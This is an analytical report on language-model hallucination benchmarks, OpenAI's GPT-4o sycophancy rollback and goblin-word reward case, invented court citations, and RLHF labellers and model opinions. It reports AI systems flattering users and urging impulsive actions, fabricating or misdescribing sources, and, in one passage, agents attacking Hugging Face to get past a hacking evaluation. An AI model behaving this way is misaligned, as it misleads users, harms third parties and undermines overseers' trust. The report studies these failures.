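Small differences between models on this test mean little. With 3,000 questions, chance can move an accuracy near 60 per cent by almost 2 points in either direction, so Fable's scores of 68 per cent in its highest setting and 67 per cent in the next one down are effectively the same. The grader also marks each reply only as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, with no category for a hedged answer. This makes "probably 1931, but I'm not sure" hard to tell apart from "1931" in the results, although the hedge would be useful to a reader.

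### Asking the same question twice

A test that asks each question once can't distinguish a model that always gets the same 59 per cent of questions right from one that has a 59 per cent chance of getting any question right. Users could learn which subjects to trust the first model on, but the second might get a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment provides some evidence on this. It withheld an answer if the model's second attempt disagreed with its first. Kalai and colleagues reported SimpleQA scores with and without a penalty for wrong answers, which allow a rough estimate of how often each model's two attempts disagreed. The last three columns are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

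| Model | Right | Wrong | Answers the model failed to repeat | Wrong among those | Wrong among answers it repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 29% | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 40% | 81% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 47% | 71% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 19% | 77% | 37% |

When asked the same questions again, Grok 4 failed to repeat nearly half of its answers, either giving a different answer or declining to answer. Most of the answers that the models failed to repeat were wrong, so a user who gets two different answers to the same question has good reason to doubt both.

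Getting the same answer twice is weaker evidence of correctness for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent of the four models, partly because it had already declined a third of the questions, yet more than a third of the answers it repeated were wrong. About an eighth of Gemini 3 Pro's repeated answers were wrong.

The check also measures how many right answers are lost through caution more cleanly than a comparison between companies does, because each model serves as its own control. For each right answer it lost, GPT-5 avoided about four wrong ones, Claude Opus 4.5 about three, Grok 4 two and a half, and Gemini 3 Pro two. Gemini had the most right answers to begin with, so it could lose the most.

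### What web search changes

With web search, models can correctly answer nearly all short questions that have well-documented answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA for the reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search. In the *Nature* experiment, GPT-5 scored 49 per cent. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3 per cent of its questions are faulty, so there is little room to improve on 95.1 per cent.

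In Google's FACTS results, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 76.4 per cent of questions from memory, GPT-5 55.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6 per cent. On a separate test that allowed web search, Hacks/Hackers reports scores of 83.8, 77.7 and 73.2 per cent. The gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 46 percentage points to 11, which suggests that a model that remembers few facts can make up most of the difference by looking things up. However, the two tests measure different tasks, so we can't attribute each model's higher score to search alone.

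Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult for models with search. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. In every prompt, the researchers told the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

An automatic judge then picked out claims, looked for the cited sources, and fetched their full text where it could, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and up to five claims from each reply. In programming, the judge read whole replies and failed any that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

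The table gives the rates for the only two models that the researchers tested both with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
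| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average error rate to 30.2 per cent, the lowest of any system in the study. With search, both models did much better on research papers and medical guidelines, but Opus did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law. The average combines a rate per claim in three fields with a rate per reply in programming, so it isn't the chance that any particular statement is wrong.

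Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.9 per cent without search. Fan and colleagues left out its results with search because their judge could not open the links it returned. They published the study in February 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so 30 per cent is the best result only among the models they tested.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

Most of the errors that remained after search were not invented sources. Fan and colleagues measured faulty references separately from other errors in answers to research questions. Search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It removes most invented references, which have embarrassed lawyers in court.

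The models were much worse at describing what the sources contain. Subtracting the faulty references from each model's total leaves the claims that cite a real source correctly but aren't supported by it. Search reduced this share from about 45 to 23 per cent of all claims for Opus, but only from about 47 to 46 per cent for GPT-5.2, even though it made GPT-5.2's references far more reliable.

In one reported example, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but misdescribed the benchmark, an error that checking only whether the paper exists would not reveal. The model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas its questions must have answers that do not change over time.

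Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. A model that can read only a title and abstract may fill in the details from memory. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Opus cited more encyclopaedic sources, which the researchers think probably explains the difference in their error rates. If so, Opus's lower rate may be due as much to choosing sources it could read as to reading them more carefully.

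The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked whether the source supported each of about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of the claims, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9 per cent. If all the judge's disagreements were in the same direction, a measured rate of 30 per cent could mean a true rate of about 18 or 42 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a difference of a few percentage points between models is still weak evidence that one makes fewer errors.

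Several other things affected the rates:

- In the fields that required citations, errors became more common as a conversation went on. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the faulty references in a model's first reply came back in later ones, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, errors became less common, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.
- Larger models did better. The average rate was 85.1 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 75.9 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 71.8 per cent for GPT-5.
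- Letting GPT-5.2 reason before answering reduced its rate on legal questions from 46.4 per cent to between 25.7 and 33.5 per cent, but a medium amount of reasoning did worse than a little. More reasoning made no difference to Opus. Models that reason for longer also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult material. Half of the research questions, for instance, concern papers with 5 to 30 citations. They also ran a smaller test of 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some questions were about invented paintings and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real.

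Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure title leaves just enough of a trace in the training data to give a guess some chance of success, while an invented title leaves none. This makes sense if models have learned to guess whenever they might be right. It also means that a test built from made-up names will overstate how well a model handles little-known real people or papers.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on abstention. When they reasoned first, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often and DeepSeek's model less often. Developers therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will be better at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

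### Developers' tests on ordinary prompts

OpenAI's own figures are far lower. For GPT-5.2, the company tested its models on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used another model with web access to check the answers. The news site Aigazine reports these results from the model's system card, OpenAI's published document on its safety and performance.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error |
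|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

By OpenAI's own measurements, the share of wrong claims fell by 47 per cent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and the share of answers with a major error fell by 34 per cent. The reductions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 were smaller, at 27 and 21 per cent, because GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5. Newer models are therefore not always more accurate than the ones they replace.

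About one in 17 of GPT-5.2's answers to OpenAI's test prompts contained a major error. Someone who asks it ten similar questions a day would get one about every two days.

OpenAI's test and HalluHard gave very different error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI found that 0.8 per cent of the model's claims were wrong. Fan and colleagues, using HalluHard, found that 46 per cent of its claims in law, research and medicine were hallucinations, even with search. Both figures are shares of claims, so the gap doesn't come from counting different things.

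The rates differ partly because the studies define error differently. OpenAI counted claims that were incorrect, while Fan and colleagues counted claims that the cited source did not support. A true statement with the wrong citation is therefore an error only under the second definition. Requiring citations also adds a source of error that most ChatGPT conversations don't have.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Most claims in everyday conversations are about things that many web pages repeat, and models rarely get these wrong. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1 per cent without web search. That is close to OpenAI's figure, which came from a different set of questions.

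Both results could be right. Suppose 2 per cent of the claims in ordinary conversations were as difficult as those in HalluHard, 40 per cent of these were wrong, and every other claim was correct. The overall error rate would be 0.8 per cent, the same as OpenAI found. A user whose work consists of obscure case law or recent medical guidance would face the 40 per cent error rate, and could learn almost nothing about it from the average over everyone else's conversations.

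## Cases from deployed systems

A test with fixed questions finds only the faults its designers thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had done well in the company's tests. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, then explained how it had trained the update and why its tests had missed the problem. A year later the company published a similar account of another fault, a growing tendency to mention goblins. Outsiders can't normally see which rewards a company used in training, so these two accounts are unusually direct evidence of how rewards can go wrong in a deployed product.

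### An update that flattered its users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets.

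The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

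Changes that each pass a test on their own can fail when combined. Suppose the old combined reward scored a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduced this lead by 0.4. The candid answer would still lead by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer would lead by 0.2 and training would favour it. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or scores, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

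OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had realised that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

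In a shorter post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer just after reading it. If people enjoy flattery at that moment, even a reward that predicts their ratings perfectly will favour it, just as it will favour long answers when labellers prefer them. Over-optimisation may have made the flattery worse, but OpenAI did not publish measurements from successive stages of training that would show how much.

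### What the tests and the testers found

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, based on their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

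Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on its favourable numbers over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a limited check because the company judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the training reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test that counts approval, whether it earns it by being useful or by flattering people.

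Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, although OpenAI said its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem. OpenAI's statement could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the warning was probably more specific than the company acknowledged.

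Four employees also said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to this version each day. The product team treated how often people came back as an important measure of success, so the update had done well on a commercial measure as well as in the thumbs ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, although the company described it as more balanced. That version dated only from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. According to the reporters, the company did not want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. Combining many changes in a single update makes this sort of choice likely, since removing an unwanted behaviour can mean giving up unrelated improvements.

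OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates and list their known limitations.

These promises address how the company makes decisions, but the commercial pressure on those decisions continued. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

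### How a playful personality spread goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and in November 2025 the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

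The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among people who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

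This difference doesn't prove that training was responsible. The instructions alone might have produced whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

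That percentage is the share of datasets in which answers with creature words received higher rewards, and OpenAI did not say how much higher. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in subject matter, but answers with goblins in them may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it did not report doing so. Either way, training would have made the word more common, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including the parts that did not raise its score.

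OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. If they doubled from 40 to 80 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, for example, they might have risen from 1 to 2 without it. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so a change that raises a word's probability in one setting can easily raise it in the other. OpenAI said only that its evidence "suggests" this transfer.

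The company then described a five-step loop that could sustain the habit. It measured some of the steps and inferred others.

| Step | Evidence OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | Known directly, because OpenAI designed the reward |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain a verbal tic | Measured in the audit of reward scores |
| 3. The tic becomes more common in answers the model writes during training | The rise was measured; the reward as its cause is a well-supported inference |
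| 4. OpenAI reuses such answers as examples for the model to imitate | Partly measured: a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many with creature words, but OpenAI did not report how many came from earlier models |
| 5. Imitating them makes the model use the tic even more | Inferred: OpenAI reported no comparison of models trained with and without these examples |

Reused answers would explain how the habit of using creature words passed from one model to the next. OpenAI saw the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting while the reward was still being applied, so reused answers aren't needed to explain that spread. GPT-5.5's behaviour is consistent with inheritance, because it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected that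 model directly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words then became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers. This is weak evidence about training, since the instructions to be playful disappeared at the same time. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. A model trained after those two changes would test the explanation better, but OpenAI did not report results for one.

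For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that prohibits mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Such an instruction suppresses the words without removing the model's tendency to use them. OpenAI also published a command that lets users delete the instruction.

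ChatGPT has overused certain phrases since its release, and in the goblin case, one such habit was traced most of the way back to a particular reward. This was possible partly because software can count how often a word appears. Someone still had to check the context, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A similar rise in sycophancy would be much harder to notice because there is no single word to search for.

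Models can also exploit weaknesses in automatic scorers. In August 2026, the research institute METR found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to get past a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### Plausible code on Stack Overflow

Factual errors caused trouble within days of ChatGPT's release. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Banned From Coding Q&A Forum Stack Overflow for Wrong Answers* (2022), dated 6 December, reports that Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers. People who lacked the expertise or willingness to check the answers were posting many of them.

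Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes Stack Overflow's moderators as saying that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was too low. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reports that thousands of these answers had swamped the volunteers who maintain the site's quality, since it often took a detailed reading by someone who knew the subject to tell that an answer was bad. The moderators decided to penalise users who kept posting ChatGPT's answers, even if a post would otherwise have been acceptable.

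If there were 3,000 answers and each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 500 hours of unpaid work, even though each answer took only a few seconds to write. Obvious nonsense would have taken much less time to deal with. A fluent wrong answer therefore takes up readers' time even if nobody ends up believing it.

The moderators did not say what share of the answers were wrong. They also saw only the answers that people chose to post, which may have been better or worse than ChatGPT's usual output. The ban was still sensible, because it depended on how much checking the volunteers could do. But it concerned the original ChatGPT and does not show how well current models write code.

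### Invented cases in court filings

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, they at first defended them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, and penalised them for standing by the false citations as well as for the original mistake.

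This case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and if the decision discusses the use of AI more than in passing. Most entries involve fake citations. He makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, and says this is a judgement call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

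Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,455 by 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on the site on 12 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day to the database both between December and May and between May and October, though courts may have decided those cases much earlier. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research in which the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both findings can be correct if many older decisions are still being discovered. Some recent decisions may also be missing from the quarterly figures.

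The total includes many cases with no recorded professional sanction against a lawyer. Vaquill downloaded the database and found that 885 of the American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

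Most of these entries don't identify the chatbot or research tool. Only 117 of the American entries involving lawyers name one. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, compared with 14 for Claude. ChatGPT may appear most often because more people use it. Between 30 and 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

The total also depends on which cases are included. Charlotin had 59 British cases in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 by 28 October. The two figures do not conflict, because Lee, a barrister, includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, and his count is four months later.

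In each case, a model made a mistake and a person failed to catch it. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft written by Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. In May 2026 a judge identified seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for reading the quoted decision, especially when its first answer was unreliable.

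Judges have also issued orders that cite non-existent cases after AI was used to prepare them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a US appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a case in October 2026 over an order that a law clerk had prepared with AI. The order cited a decision that did not exist, quoted invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. An Oklahoma judge admitted that one of his orders cited two non-existent cases he had got from ChatGPT. Invented law is more dangerous in an order than in a lawyer's filing, because the order takes effect and there may be no opponent to check it first.

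### What the counts leave out

We can't turn Charlotin's total of court cases into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The total could rise even if models invented citations less often. If lawyers and litigants used AI for ten times as many filings, and the share with an invented citation fell by half, the number of filings with one would still rise fivefold. Courts have also learned what to look for, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

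Controlled tests can measure how often a tool hallucinates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time on the researchers' questions. The share of such mistakes that reach a judge depends on how carefully lawyers read the results, and neither the test nor the database measures that.

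Courts are also better than most places at exposing invented citations, because the other side has a strong reason to check them and can easily find out whether a decision exists. Misdescriptions of real decisions are harder to catch, and misdescribed sources were the main problem in Fan and colleagues' tests with web search. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a tax bill usually have no opponent looking for mistakes, so the scarcity of public cases in those fields is not good evidence that the answers are more accurate.

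Journalists' cases have a similar limit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases are reason enough to take the danger seriously, but the reporters were looking for them and can't say how common they are. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o was available for less than a week, so it can't account for crises that occurred throughout the spring and summer.

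OpenAI has the records to calculate rates. After it released GPT-5, it examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people develop these conditions without using a chatbot, so the figure does not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar people who used ChatGPT differently, or follow the same people over time.

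OpenAI's accounts of sycophancy and goblins have a different weakness. The company chose which measurements to publish, and outsiders can't repeat its audit without the rewards, the training data and the intermediate versions of the models. Its admission that it ignored its own testers is believable because it was embarrassing, but the reporters still found details it had left out. In both cases, users noticed the fault before OpenAI explained it. They would be much less likely to notice if a reward made answers slightly less accurate without changing their tone or vocabulary.

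## Studies of the labellers and of the opinions models learn from them

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it did not say who the labellers were, but it had said much more about the people who labelled InstructGPT's answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The reward model learned from these contractors' rankings, so it matters how OpenAI chose and instructed them.

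### The people who labelled InstructGPT

Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged text that might upset people, such as violent, sexual or political material, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7. The researchers looked for at least 75 per cent agreement and an average mark of 6, but didn't apply these cut-offs strictly.

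OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offensive speech about many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic group. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rest of the test mostly measured agreement with OpenAI's staff, so a candidate with different but reasonable views about what was offensive was less likely to be hired.

Nineteen labellers, just under half of the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Twenty-two per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three-quarters were under 35 and nobody was 65 or over. Nearly 90 per cent had a degree. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian, a group that probably includes the Bangladeshis because the published results list no South Asian category. Each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points, and the labellers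 who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a survey of 21 labellers from OpenAI's earlier team, who were more likely to be White and American than those on the later team. The two papers appeared only 18 months apart and their labellers differed, so neither is a reliable guide to who labelled ChatGPT's answers or those of later models.

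InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, which could reflect mistakes or differences in preference. If every pair of answers has a better one and each labeller independently picks the wrong one 16 per cent of the time, two labellers will agree on about 73 per cent of pairs. They will also agree on 73 per cent if everyone has the same preference on 46 per cent of pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest. More careful labelling would raise agreement in the first case but not in the second. Researchers would need repeated judgements of the same pairs to tell these cases apart, but OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons, to save money.

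Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labellers, who supplied no training data and took no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original labellers, so screening doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistent labels.

This result makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. It is much weaker evidence that the model suited people in general. Both groups of labellers came from the same two companies. GPT-3 was also easy to beat because it often did not follow the instruction at all, and people who disagree about religion or politics can still agree that an answer should address the question.

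### Instructions, researchers and customers

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group of people rather than to human values in general. That group included the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

For the final evaluation, the researchers instructed labellers to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. But labellers were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A lively restaurant guide with one wrong opening time might therefore rank above a vague but accurate one, but a guide to drug doses with one wrong figure should not. Each labeller had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant, so the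 labels combined the researchers' judgement with the labellers' own.

For borderline cases, the researchers told labellers to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. People may want more tact from a customer assistant than from a friend or a newspaper, so a labeller who followed this instruction might reward tact even if she personally preferred bluntness.

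Small changes in a question can also change what a labeller reports. In Coyne's comparison of possible wordings, a labeller asked "Which best fits company policy?" has to apply someone else's rule. A labeller asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to estimate other people's opinions, and one asked whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all has to make their own decision. The same person could reasonably answer each question differently for the same text. Ouyang and colleagues said that researchers needed to study how instructions and the design of the labelling screen affect the data, and in turn the model.

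OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because they supplied about 80 per cent of the prompts used for rankings. Most had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own contacts. Labellers couldn't see why a customer had written a prompt or how she would use the answer. They had more control over the written examples, for which they wrote the answers and 89 per cent of the prompts. That figure is partly inflated because the researchers turned some labeller-written templates into several examples.

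Few of the prompts concerned moral or political questions. About 8 per cent of the ranking prompts asked for opinionated content, and about 1 per cent asked for a moral judgement. If labellers' political views affected InstructGPT, they must have done so through these prompts or indirectly, for instance through the tone and kinds of argument that labellers preferred in answers to other prompts.

### Models and American opinion polls

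Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to each option with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

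The comparison takes account of the order of the options. "A fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is, so a model that gives the nearer answer should get a better score. If a question has N options, the score is:

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The distance is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. A score of 1 means the two sets match exactly.

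Suppose 40 per cent of people choose "a great deal", 30 per cent the next option, 20 per cent the third and 10 per cent "not at all". A model that always chooses "a great deal", the most common answer, is 1 step away on average and scores 0.67. A model that gives all four options equal probability is half a step away and scores 0.83. The second model scores higher, although it favours no answer, because the measure rewards a realistic spread of opinion.

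The table compares OpenAI's pretrained davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
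| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Text-davinci-003 was further than the earlier davinci model from the opinions of every group, and the gap grew most for very conservative people and those on low incomes. Davinci had been about equally close to conservatives and liberals, but text-davinci-003 was noticeably closer to liberals, and to richer people than to poorer ones.

Much of the general decline probably comes from reduced variety in the model's answers. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, and its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common answer among liberals and moderates more than the actual range of answers in either group, which they compare to a caricature. A researcher who recorded only the model's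 top answer would have concluded that it represented Democrats very well.

For scale, the researchers also compared groups of people in the same way. All 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

No model leaned the same way on every subject. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on topics such as religion, so a single political label describes it poorly.

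### How much of the skew comes from labellers

The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-paid groups. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the InstructGPT survey, in which the labellers were young and mostly graduates. They also warn against inferring the labellers' opinions from the models' opinions, because OpenAI had not published the data or described the workers behind its commercial models.

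Caution is also needed because only 17 per cent of the InstructGPT labellers surveyed were American, and graduates in the Philippines or Bangladesh may not share the views of wealthy American liberals. Davinci and text-davinci-003 may also differ in ways other than their use of human feedback.

AI21's results suggest that feedback training does not always cause such a shift. When the company trained its j1-grande model on human feedback, the score for very conservative people fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, while the score for very liberal people barely changed, from 0.780 to 0.782. AI21 and OpenAI probably used different labellers, instructions and training methods, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these produced OpenAI's larger shift.

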